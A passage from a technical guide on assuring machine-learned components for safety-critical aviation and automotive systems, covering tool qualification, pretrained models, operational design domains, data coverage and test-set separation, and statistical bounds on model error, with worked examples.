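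The engineers now have to find out whether the gap matters. Most of the missing pictures show wet streets and were removed because raindrops on the windscreen had blurred them, but the detector is supposed to work in rain. The engineer had also run his program on the test set. According to the test report, the model missed 6 of 9,000 pedestrians in rain, so it found 99.93% of them and met the 99.9% requirement. But the program had removed another 3,000 pedestrians in rain from the test pictures, and the model misses 42 of those. With them included, it misses 48 of 12,000, so it finds only 99.6% and does not meet the requirement.

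The team can restore the pictures and retrain, but because it has now seen the failures, it will probably need a new test set too. If the 1,900 pictures had been duplicates of others, the auditor would have reported the same fault even though the detector would have been no worse.

### When a tool needs its own evidence

The program on the laptop was a tool, and nobody had checked what it did. In aviation, developers who use a tool to replace or reduce a required activity, and do not verify its output, must qualify the tool, which means showing that it works. DO-330, the standard for tool qualification, has five levels. The strictest is for tools, such as code generators, that could put an error into the most critical software. The lightest is for tools that could at worst fail to detect an error. EASA extends qualification to the computers and software used to train models, in proportion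 to how much the applicant relies on them.

In its 2026 summary for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA applies the same principle to AI tools in approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

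The need for qualification therefore depends on how people use the tool. Suppose a language model, an AI system that generates text and code, writes the function that calculates the car's stopping distance. If one engineer reviews the code against the requirement and another writes the tests, the code gets the same checks as a human programmer's. But if the language model also writes the tests, they are not an independent check, because the same mistake may appear in both the code and the tests. For example, if the code is correct only for dry roads, the tests may cover only dry roads too, and the code will pass.

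Developers are also building AI tools for certification documents. Ryan mentions certification assistance among the applications shown at EASA's AI Days, and Stoppa (2025), in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*, proposes using language models partly because people struggle to keep data traceable by hand across so many regulations. A tool that drafted a table linking 4,000 requirements to their tests could save weeks, but fully verifying the table would take up much of the time saved, because somebody would have to open every requirement and test and look for links the tool had missed. If a reviewer checks only 200 rows, the output is not fully verified, and under EASA's principle the organisation should qualify the tool.

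A language model would be difficult to qualify under DO-330, which has developers write down what a tool must do and test it against those requirements. This works for a tool with a narrow job, but a language model accepts any text, and its provider may replace it with a new version at short notice. Detailed guidance is still being developed. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027. The draft of ISO 22440, on AI in functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems (*Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling*, 2026).

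### Models and data from outside

Teams often start from a model that somebody else has published and continue training it on their own pictures. This is called transfer learning. It works because the early layers of an image model learn to detect edges and colours, which are useful for many tasks. The team can leave those layers as they are and train the rest with fewer pictures.

The team can keep complete records of its own training, but for the published model it has only a file of weights and whatever documentation came with it. It may not be able to find out which pictures the original developers used or discarded, who labelled them, or how many attempts failed before the published version. Hu and Prakash warn that hidden bias in open data sets and pretrained models makes assurance much harder. They also cite the security company JFrog, which found about 100 malicious models on Hugging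 Face, a website for sharing models. A matching hash shows that the team received the file the website offered, but that file could still be malicious.

The missing history also weakens the test. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no pictures with the training and validation sets. If the team takes its test pictures from the internet, the original developers may have trained on the same ones, and nobody can check. The team can avoid this by photographing the test scenes after the model's publication date.

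EASA accepts some substitutes for the missing history. Before reusing a model, the team compares its purpose, operating conditions and performance with what the new system needs, and considers whether the documentation is adequate. It also builds its own test set and measures the model on it. If the team uses a bought or open model without further training, it can rely on the supplier's documentation for several objectives about training, including reproducibility. If that documentation is insufficient, the team has to meet those objectives directly. A team without the original data cannot rerun the training, so this requirement may rule out an open model with poor records.

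EASA also asks the team to deactivate unused functions, which is hard to do in a neural network. If the published model recognises 80 kinds of object and the team needs only one, it can ignore the other 79 outputs, but the same weights help to compute all 80 and will still be in the car.

The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper may be more flexible. mefby reports that it would allow off-the-shelf models, including language models, within strict limits on how critical the application is and after careful evaluation of their performance. EASA would then accept product tests in place of some of the missing records, but only where a failure could do limited harm.

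### Whether a good process makes a safe product

A detector could have all these records in perfect order and still miss people. The FAA's worry that the draft aviation standard depends too much on process is one form of this objection. Morikawa and Matsubara explain why it is especially serious for machine learning. In their view, conventional software works as designed, so a reliable process can make its behaviour reliable, but a learned model generalises from a limited number of examples, so its output can be wrong even if the team followed a completely reliable process in designing and implementing it.

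They still think the process worth assessing. They adapted Automotive SPICE, the car industry's usual scheme for assessing software processes, to the training of models, and they advise developers to record evidence for each practice and explain it to independent authorities. In their scheme, however, such an assessment counts only as evidence of a reliable process. To show that the output is reliable, the developer needs something else, such as a measured rate of dangerous failures. (They also considered whether four explanation techniques could help with quality management of the learning process, and concluded that none could.)

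Even for ordinary software, there is little evidence that a stricter process leads to fewer failures. A Level A developer meets more objectives than a Level C developer, but nobody has established how much each extra objective lowers the failure rate. In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), Andy German reported that analysis tools run on existing aircraft software found little difference in the number of anomalies between Level A and Level B code. An anomaly need not cause a failure, so this result isn't decisive, but one would hope to see fewer anomalies in Level A code.

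Aviation's record gives some support to process standards. Airliners have relied on software to control their flight since the 1980s, and investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal airliner crash to code that failed to meet its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor, as its requirements allowed. The fault was in the requirements rather than the code, but the requirements had also been through an approved development process. It is impossible to tell from the record which practices deserve the credit, since airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and decades of corrections from experience.

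John Rushby, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini suggested how process standards might work in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). They treat a good process as a reason to believe that a program has no faults at all, rather than as evidence of a particular failure rate. Let p be the probability that the program is free of faults, and q the probability that it fails on any one use if it does have a fault. The probability that it gets through n uses without failing is then

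p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. If the process justifies 90% confidence that the program has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail, however long the fleet flies. Testing alone can't give this assurance. After 10,000 hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of another 10,000 failure-free hours is only about 50%. But tests and early service can show that q is small, which makes a failure in the next few years unlikely even if the program has a fault.

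This explains how process evidence could support a level of reliability that nobody can test for. Somebody still has to justify the 90%. The 2014 paper proposes experiments to validate the theory but does not report their results.

The theory helps much less with a learned model. The pedestrian detector's developers know that it misses some people, so the probability that it is free of faults, meaning that it never misses anyone, is zero. Only the second term is left. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent, it has a 37% chance of finding all of the next 1,000 and a 0.005% chance of finding all of the next 10,000, however good the developers' record-keeping is.

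Confidence that a program has no faults can still help if the program is a simple check on the model. In 2012 Littlewood and Rushby analysed systems with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. One channel is complex, and the other is simple enough that it may have no faults. They showed that the chance of the system failing on a given occasion is at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple channel has a fault. If a model is wrong 1 time in 1,000 and its check has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance of the system failing is at most 1 in 100,000.

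Morikawa and Matsubara propose a similar arrangement, in which engineers develop an independent monitor to the full assurance level and treat the model as not safety-related. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), the report of a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, concludes that such monitors could keep a system adequately safe if they can detect and intercept bad behaviour in time. For the network that recommends cruising altitudes, a short program could reject any altitude above the aircraft's ceiling. Such a check is much harder to write for the pedestrian detector, because a program that noticed a missed pedestrian in the picture would have to find pedestrians itself.

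## Defining the operating conditions and showing that the data cover them

If no simple program can catch a model's mistakes, the developers have to show that the model itself seldom makes them. The error rate they measure will hold only for conditions like those in their data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, therefore calls it essential that the inputs in service match the distribution identified during development.

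An earlier project by EASA and Daedalean studied a system that uses a camera to guide light aircraft to a runway. It is a good example because Daedalean has published the system's operating limits and a fair amount about its data.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report for the FAA, describes a landing guidance system that uses two neural networks. The first finds the runway in the camera image, and the second estimates exactly where the runway's edges and near end lie. Ordinary software then looks up the runway's real width in a database and calculates the aircraft's position from how wide the runway appears. A display shows the pilot whether the aircraft is too high, too low or off to one side.

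One hazard is that the system gives wrong guidance during landing without any warning. At 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) from the runway, an aircraft descending at the usual angle of 3° should be about 32 metres up. If the display shows 3° when the true angle is 2°, the aircraft is only about 21 metres up, and there may be trees below. EASA rates the system's worst failures as hazardous even though it only displays information. On an airliner that would mean Level B, where EASA does not yet accept learned components, but regulators set lower levels for light aircraft.

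From this hazard, safety engineers can derive a limit on the error in the displayed angle, such as 0.3° (an invented figure). They divide this allowance among the camera mounting, the network and the conversion software, then use the geometry to calculate how far the network may misplace the runway in the picture. EASA describes requirements for this network that limit errors over a sequence of pictures. This makes sense because later software smooths the results, so one bad picture does little harm, but a long run of errors in the same direction could bring the aircraft down short of the runway.

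The requirement also has to say when the limit applies. Nobody expects the network to find a runway under snow.

### The system's domain and the network's domain

EASA uses two terms for operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) describes the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes them in more detail for the learned component. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the whole system, so an ODD from a car project is roughly what EASA calls an OD. Balduzzi and colleagues give these limits for the landing system:

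| Condition | Whole system | Network that measures the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | The same |
| Height | 100 to 2,300 feet above the ground | The same |
| Light | Day, with the sun more than 5° above the horizon | Picture brightness between 30 and 140 |
| Visibility | At least 4 km | Contrast between 25 and 95, sharpness above 4.5 |
| Runway | Hard surface, clear markings, listed in the database | Completely visible in the picture |

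The network needs its own operating limits because it receives only pixels. During a test flight at dusk, the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made the pictures darker than the scene looked to the people on board. A pilot might still have called the conditions daylight when the pictures were already too dark for the network.

The network's range can be narrower than the system's, but then something else has to cover the difference, for example by switching the guidance off. EASA also allows a wider range in exceptional cases, to improve the model's performance. Some ranges depend on others. For example, at a distance of 0.3 nautical miles, an aircraft on the steepest permitted slope of 8° is only about 280 feet above the runway, so the upper height limit of 2,300 feet matters only much further out.

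The ODD provides some of the traceability that ordinary software has. EASA requires developers to trace each ODD parameter to the corresponding OD parameter, where one exists, and to collect data in accordance with the ODD. A reviewer can therefore start from "visibility at least 4 km", find the permitted range of contrast, and look up the training pictures and test scores near the lower limit. This lets her work out which pictures should exist, although she still can't trace the requirement to the model's weights.

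EASA says what an ODD must achieve but not how to write one. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose five steps:

1. Describe how people will use the system, including what happens outside its intended conditions.
2. Define the OD in a table.
3. Break the system into functions and decide which of them a model will perform.
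4. Define the ODD in a table that gives the range and the distribution of each parameter.
5. Use the ODD to help choose the model's inputs.

The distribution matters because a range can specify that rain is allowed, but not how often it will rain. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Pai and Escorihuela (2023) also define the domain through the parameters of the data. They contrast this with the approach used for self-driving cars, where developers start from driving scenarios.

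To validate their framework, Werner and colleagues applied it to PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress tables of advice too large for certified aircraft computers. The resulting ODD was more detailed than others defined for the same task. This is modest validation, since a more detailed ODD can still omit an important condition. Collision avoidance is also a favourable case, because its inputs are a few numbers, such as distances and speeds, each with a natural range. Werner and colleagues say that the framework meets only some of EASA's objectives and isn't sufficient for a complete assurance case.

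### Requirements on the data

After defining the ODD, the team writes data quality requirements. EASA wants these requirements to cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling, their protection against corruption, whether they are still up to date, and how well they cover the domain.

To track where its data came from, Daedalean keeps every recording, set of labels, data set and trained network in a store where nobody can change or delete anything. Each item carries a hash of its own contents and the hashes of the items it came from, so an engineer can trace a network back to the flights on which its data were recorded. If a developer buys pictures from a supplier, EASA allows the record of origin to start later, provided the developer explains how the source was managed up to that point.

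A trained person needs about 20 seconds to mark the runway in one picture, so labelling the more than 200,000 real pictures in the project represents over 1,100 hours of work. Small errors in the labels can matter. If a distant runway is 20 pixels wide but is labelled as 21, the calculated distance is about 5% too short, or nearly 180 metres at 2 nautical miles. Random errors in both directions partly cancel out in training, but if all the labellers mark the runway slightly too wide, the network will learn to do the same. EASA reports that several people worked independently on the labels and their validation, and that reviewers combined manual checks with statistical sampling.

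Even well-known data sets contain wrong labels. In slides on the MLEAP research project, EASA (2024) reports that the open-source tool Cleanlab flagged 120 labelling errors among 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular collections. If 3.3% of the labels in a pedestrian detection test were wrong, a perfect detector would score 96.7%, so the test could not show whether a detector met a 99.9% requirement.

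The slides also define a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and as representative if its main characteristics occur about as often as they will in service. These two properties can conflict. If one landing in 100 takes place in rain under a low sun, a representative set of 10,000 pictures has only 100 taken in those conditions, which may be too few to learn from. Adding 2,000 more makes the set more complete but less representative. For the test set, the team can avoid this conflict by scoring each condition separately and weighting the scores by how often the condition occurs.

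### Keeping the test pictures separate

The test set must share no pictures with the training and validation sets, though EASA may relax this rule where a failure would do little harm. The rule is too weak for video. Daedalean's camera recorded six pictures a second, and a light aircraft on approach moves roughly 36 metres in a second, so consecutive pictures would be taken only about six metres apart. If a team put 85% of such pictures into the training set at random, about 98% of the remaining pictures would have an immediate neighbour in it. No picture would be in both sets, but the test would mostly measure how well the network had memorised the training pictures.

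In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2020) measured this kind of leakage in CIFAR-100, a popular collection of small photographs, and found that 10% of the test pictures had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. When they replaced those test pictures with new ones, the models they tested scored worse.

Balduzzi and colleagues address this problem with several validation sets of about 2,000 pictures each. One is a random selection of real pictures, on which they expect the network to do nearly as well as on the training set. Three others hold whole landings that they kept out of the training set, which does include other landings at the same airfields. The last holds landings on runways that do not appear in the training set, so its score is the best evidence of how the system will do at a new airport.

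They did not collect a separate test set, because the system was still being designed and a suitable one would have taken a lot of time and money. The validation sets can only partly replace it, since developers use them to choose between models. The data are also limited because they came from only 14 airports, and 14 is a more relevant sample size than 200,000 for judging how the network handles an unfamiliar place.

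### Counting pictures in each combination of conditions

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the domain into cells and counting the data in each. The following example uses invented counts, but the recording rate and the length of a landing approach come from Daedalean.

A team has filmed 40 approaches. Each lasts 90 seconds, which at six pictures a second gives 540 pictures, or 21,600 in all. The team divides distance into four equal bands, the height of the sun into three, weather into three and runways into two types (those equipped for precision approaches and the rest), which makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 cells. Every approach passes through all four distance bands and leaves about 135 pictures in each, so the counts are the same at every distance:

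| Runway and sun | Clear | Overcast | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, low sun | 405 | 135 | 0 |
| Precision, middle | 810 | 405 | 135 |
| Precision, high sun | 945 | 270 | 0 |
| Other, low sun | 135 | 0 | 0 |
| Other, middle | 675 | 270 | 135 |
| Other, high sun | 810 | 270 | 0 |

Five of these 18 combinations are empty. Each combination covers four distance bands, so 20 of the 72 cells have no pictures. Another 16 cells have 135 pictures from a single approach, all showing the same runway on the same day, so the team knows much less about those cells than the count suggests.

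The team can use the table to decide what to film next, and Daedalean periodically repeated its own coverage analysis for this purpose. But 72 cells describe a landing very crudely. Balduzzi and colleagues also list the aircraft's sideways deviation, angle of descent, heading, pitch and roll. Dividing each of these into three bands raises the total to 17,496 cells. Adding four seasons, five kinds of terrain, three runway widths, whether the runway lights are on, and whether a parallel runway is in view raises it to 4,199,040. A set of 200,000 pictures would leave at least 95% of these cells empty.

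Some of the empty cells describe impossible situations, which experts can rule out. For the rest, the team can cover every pair of conditions rather than every full combination. This is feasible because the 14 parameters above give only 854 pairs, but it can miss a danger that arises from three conditions at once, such as a low sun ahead reflecting off a wet runway.

MLEAP tried a related method, a graph-based analysis that finds the largest uncovered patterns. In the table above, it would replace the list of 20 empty cells with three gaps: rain with a low sun, rain with a high sun, and overcast weather with a low sun on the second type of runway. The EASA slides recommend it mainly for data with few parameters, each with a limited set of values. The result depends on how many pictures are considered enough to cover a combination.

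### Testing whether one parameter has the right distribution

To check representativeness, the team must instead compare its data with the conditions expected in service. Suppose weather records show that 55% of landings take place in clear weather, 30% under cloud and 15% in rain. Among 40 approaches, the team would expect 22 in clear weather, 12 under cloud and 6 in rain. The table shows 28, 10 and 2.

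A chi-square test measures the mismatch. For each kind of weather, the team squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number, then adds the results:

(28 − 22)²/22 + (10 − 12)²/12 + (2 − 6)²/6 ≈ 4.6

With three categories, a representative sample would give a result above 6.0 only 5% of the time. The result here is lower, so the data pass, even though they have a third of the expected rain and 20 empty cells. Forty approaches are too few for the test to detect the shortage. If the team mistakenly counted all 21,600 pictures as independent, the same formula would give about 2,500 and the data would fail. The test is valid only if the team counts independent items, and it is easy to get this wrong with video.

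A pass is also weak evidence that the images as a whole cover the operating conditions. The team could have filmed every approach over flat farmland and got the same weather figures. It could add a test for terrain, but it would then need tests for roads that look like runways, solar farms, floods and other features. EASA accepts that such tests may be too shallow for images, and that nobody can codify every possible background.

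One alternative it describes is a program that estimates how likely a whole picture is to belong to the intended domain. To check the program, the team needs pictures from inside the domain, which should score high, and from outside it, which should score low. The pictures don't need labels, so this takes fairly little work. However, somebody still has to choose the outside pictures, and a program that rejects unrelated ones, such as photographs of cats, may still accept a runway in fog when fog is outside the domain.

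### What MLEAP found

MLEAP was a two-year project to find practical ways of meeting EASA's objectives for learned models. The European Union funded it, and it finished in May 2024. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the software company Numalis ran the project. They found more than 80 methods of judging how complete and representative a data set is, and selected about 20 to test. They started with simple public data sets, then moved on to three aviation systems: one that transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, one that finds damage in photographs of aircraft, and one that helps drones avoid collisions.

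The collision system's data set is known to be complete, because its networks only have to reproduce existing tables. The researchers plotted the data using principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to two or three while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Gaps in such a plot can point to missing data. The plot showed regular patterns, but some actions were far more common than others, and the researchers were still unsure whether the data were representative, or even easy to learn from.

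The damage photographs had a more basic problem, with 5,225 pictures of dents but only 37 of lightning strikes. Those 37 were divided into 28 for training, 6 for validation and 3 for testing. The system is meant to find both kinds of damage with more than 95% accuracy, but three test pictures can't support that claim for lightning strikes, since a model that finds only 37% of strikes would still find all three about one time in 20. A simple count for each class is enough to reveal this problem, and may be the most useful check in practice.

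Cleanlab found 143 near-duplicates among the 3,659 training pictures of dents and 5 among the 522 test pictures. These counts don't measure leakage, which depends on duplicates between the two sets, because they only cover duplicates within each set. Cleanlab's results also depend partly on a trained model. The model for damage was only 75% accurate, compared with 97% for the MNIST model, so the results for damage deserve less trust.

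The damage team had enlarged its data by augmentation, which means adding altered copies of existing pictures. In the plots, the enlarged set was denser but covered a smaller area, which the team interpreted as better completeness and worse representativeness. The team also recorded which parts of the network each picture activated. The patterns were much the same with the original and the augmented pictures, so the team concluded that the model was not learning from the augmentation. This evidence is indirect, and comparing how many dents the model finds with and without the altered copies would be more convincing. It is still a good reason not to count each altered copy as a new picture.

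For speech, the researchers tried four kinds of embedding (a list of numbers that a network uses to represent a recording). They hoped that instructions with similar meanings would have similar numbers, so that gaps would reveal which kinds of instruction were missing from the data, but none of the four captured meaning.

Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness in *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's final report. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors. No method was sufficient alone, and all needed rigorous analysis by experts. They recommend using the ODD to specify in advance what data to collect, and the trained model to find where the data need adjusting. Neither helps much with a condition that is missing from both the ODD and the data, because no test will show the model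 failing on it.

### Conditions nobody listed

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A table of data coverage based on the same assumption would have had no cell for such pedestrians, so it would not have shown the developers whether they lacked data on them.

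To prevent this, EASA relies largely on experts in both the aircraft system and the model, who should review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. Reviewers can miss conditions they don't think of, so it helps to search for these deliberately. For example, Daedalean's test flights included aggressive manoeuvres and approaches at the edges of the permitted angles. Teams can also search accident reports and, once a system is in service, watch for inputs that don't fit the domain.

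### Filling the gaps with synthetic pictures

A team that finds an empty cell may want to fill it with computer-generated pictures. Filming rain under a low sun at 14 airports would take a long time, while a simulator can produce thousands of perfectly labelled examples overnight. Balduzzi and colleagues used more than 30,000 synthetic pictures alongside real ones. They set some of the synthetic pictures aside as a validation set to check how closely the simulation resembled real data, and did not treat the score on that set as a guide to real-world performance.

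In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) trained a general image-recognition network only on generated pictures and tested it on real photographs. It got about 65% right, compared with about 73% for the same type of network trained on real photographs. However, adding generated pictures to the real ones improved the results.

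Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training*, also found that classifiers gained much less from additional synthetic pictures than from real ones, mainly because the image generators could not produce some of the things the classifiers had to recognise. Synthetic pictures were more useful when real ones were scarce, which is encouraging for rare conditions. But a generator trained on few examples of a condition may draw it badly, and a simulator shows only the effects that somebody programmed. If simulated rain falls through the air but never leaves drops on the lens, the pictures will fill the cell for rain without preparing the network for a wet lens.

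EASA prefers real data for the test set, supplemented by synthetic data where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of safe flight. The coverage table should therefore count real and synthetic pictures separately. Where a cell depends on synthetic pictures, the team can film a few real approaches in the same conditions and compare the network's errors on the two kinds. If the errors are much larger on the real pictures, the cell is not yet covered.

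## Measuring performance and knowing how far the figure can be trusted

Once the test pictures cover the operating conditions, the team has to choose how to measure performance. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the most familiar measure but often a poor one for safety. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 contain a pedestrian, a program that never reports one is 99% accurate.

Engineers measure missed pedestrians and false detections separately. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real pedestrians that the model finds. A program that never reports anyone has a recall of zero. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real pedestrians. Poor recall can make a car hit people and poor precision can make it brake unnecessarily, so each hazard needs its own measure and limit.

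A performance measure can suit the task without reflecting how dangerous each error is. For the system that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, Galibert and colleagues aim for a word error rate of 10%. That allows two errors in a 20-word instruction, and a wrong greeting counts the same as a wrong altitude. A measure tied to the hazard would count the instructions in which a runway, altitude or heading was transcribed incorrectly.

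### Deriving the measure from the hazard

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a limit on a network's errors from a hazard. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a No Entry sign. Losing the warning is a minor failure, so the whole function is allowed to fail about once in 1,000 flight hours. Safety engineers divide this allowance among the components, and the part that detects signs is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

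The network sees each sign in 12 successive pictures, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more pictures. If the network misses it in any one picture with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is

Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

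where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is 0.124. Pai sets the limit for the network at 0.1, which brings the result down to about 1 in 20,000. A network that misses a sign in one picture out of ten can therefore be good enough for this system.

This depends heavily on the misses being independent. If a parked truck half hides the sign in one picture, it probably does so in the next. In the extreme case, where the network finds a given sign in all 12 pictures or in none, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

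### What an average can hide

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the signs are dirty, and that the network misses clean signs in 5% of pictures and dirty ones in 60%. Its average miss rate is about 5.6%, which is below the 10% limit. But about two in three dirty signs will be missed in 7 or more of their 12 pictures, so the system fails to warn the pilot at about one in 150 of all signs. That is 33 times the permitted rate, and nearly all the failures involve dirty signs.

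The team can find such a problem by scoring each condition separately and applying the limit to the worst score. For a medical device, the conditions would include patient groups. This works only for recorded conditions, so the test data need a label for "dirty" as well as for "No Entry".

### The generalisation gap

A score describes the data a team already has, and safety depends on the data the model will meet later. The generalisation gap is the difference between the model's error on the data used to develop it and its error in operation. Nobody can measure the second error in advance, so EASA asks developers for a bound on the gap:

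P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is smaller than ε. This probability refers to the randomness in collecting the data. If δ = 0.01, at most about one in 100 teams collecting data this way would get a sample so unrepresentative that the gap was ε or more. A δ of 0.01 does not mean that 99% of the model's answers are right. For a model that answers yes or no, Pai shows that the error in operation equals the probability of failure on a random input, so a bound on the error is also a bound on a failure rate that safety engineers can use.

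The classic bounds rest on theory that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971. They depend on the VC dimension of a type of model, which is the largest number of examples that models of this type can label in every possible way. Straight lines, for example, have a VC dimension of three, because a line can separate three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, provided that the points are not in a row, but no set of four points allows this.

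EASA's concept paper gives this version:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here d is the VC dimension, N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. If d is one million, N is ten million and δ is 0.01, the top of the fraction is about 3 million, because ln(20) is about 3.0. Dividing by N gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55. For a model that gets 1% of its training examples wrong, the bound therefore guarantees only that it will get less than 56% wrong in operation, whereas random guessing on a yes-or-no question would get about 50% wrong.

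The team would need about 124 billion examples to bring the gap down to 0.01. The bound is this loose because it must hold for every possible distribution of inputs and every model of the given type, including one that has memorised its training data. Trained networks usually do much better than this worst case, but the formula doesn't account for this.

### Whether newer bounds are usable

In 2024 EASA judged that the bounds for large networks were often too loose unless an unreasonable amount of training data was used, but thought that tighter ones might appear. Researchers have since improved the bounds, but not enough for a safety case.

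*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes the classical bounds as often vacuous for modern networks, meaning that they guarantee nothing of practical use. Many bounds from PAC-Bayes theory, a newer approach that starts from a prior distribution over models, are also vacuous. The paper offers bounds for choosing a prompt (the text that instructs a language model), which is a narrower problem than choosing the weights.

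*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtains an error bound for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that is better than guessing. It measures error in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives an error of 15.62 bits. The model's measured error is 7.37 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 165 equally likely tokens, but the bound guarantees only 14.84 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 29,000. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

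Other papers, such as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), offer "non-vacuous" bounds for other kinds of training, but the term only means that a bound is tighter than a trivial one. Galibert and colleagues warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so engineers who use them to choose between networks could pick the worse one.

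*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical bounds remain too loose for large networks. It reports that EASA's proposed Issue 03 splits the old objective into one part before training and one after. To avoid relying on statistics, the engineers trained small networks to reproduce tables of collision avoidance advice, then tested them on every entry, about 2 million for horizontal manoeuvres and 36 million for vertical ones. The networks gave the right advice for 99.65% and 97.77% of entries on average, respectively. They stored the right advice for the remaining entries in a lookup table, which the system checks first.

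The gap is then exactly zero for every entry. This is much stronger evidence than any bound, but it applies to a simplified system. In the horizontal tables, for example, both aircraft always fly at the same speed. Real positions also fall between the entries, so the system has to round them to the nearest one. A camera can produce far too many different pictures to check this way.

### A bound from the test set

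Most teams can get a much better bound from their test set, as EASA also suggests. They fix the model first and then test it on independent cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the error in the test and the error in operation:

difference ≤ √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

With n = 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.01, ln(2/δ) = ln(200), which is about 5.3. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 gives 0.000265, and the square root is about 0.016. The formula does not include the size of the model, so the result is the same for a network of any size.

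Pai uses the formula to calculate how many cases to collect. The network may miss signs in 10% of test pictures, and the system can tolerate 12.4%. To leave a safety margin, Pai sets the permitted error at half the difference, or 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the team then needs 26,393 independent samples. Pai suggests that the same procedure could set the size of the training set, but this is doubtful because the formula holds for a model fixed before the data were drawn, whereas training chooses the model to fit the data.

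Repeated testing weakens the guarantee for the same reason. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on one test set but warn that this must be carefully controlled. If a team fixes 30 candidates in advance and tests them all, it can replace δ with δ/30, which raises the bound only from 0.016 to 0.021. This correction does not work if the team adjusts each candidate after seeing how the last one performed.

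A margin of 1.6 percentage points is acceptable when the limit is 10%, but it is too large for the pedestrian detector, which may miss only 0.1% of pedestrians. Even if the detector missed nobody in 10,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality would still allow a miss rate of up to 1.6%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 2.6 million cases. The inequality has to hold even for error rates near 50%, where test results vary most by chance, so its margin is much wider than necessary when errors are rare.

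### How many cases without a failure are enough

If a model fails on 1 case in 10,000, its chance of getting through n independent cases without failing is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 29,956. A team that sees no failures in that many cases can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through them all.

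| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases, 95% confidence | Failure-free cases, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 test cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. A model that is only slightly better than required will therefore usually fail a small test. For example, a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 2,995 pedestrians in a test.

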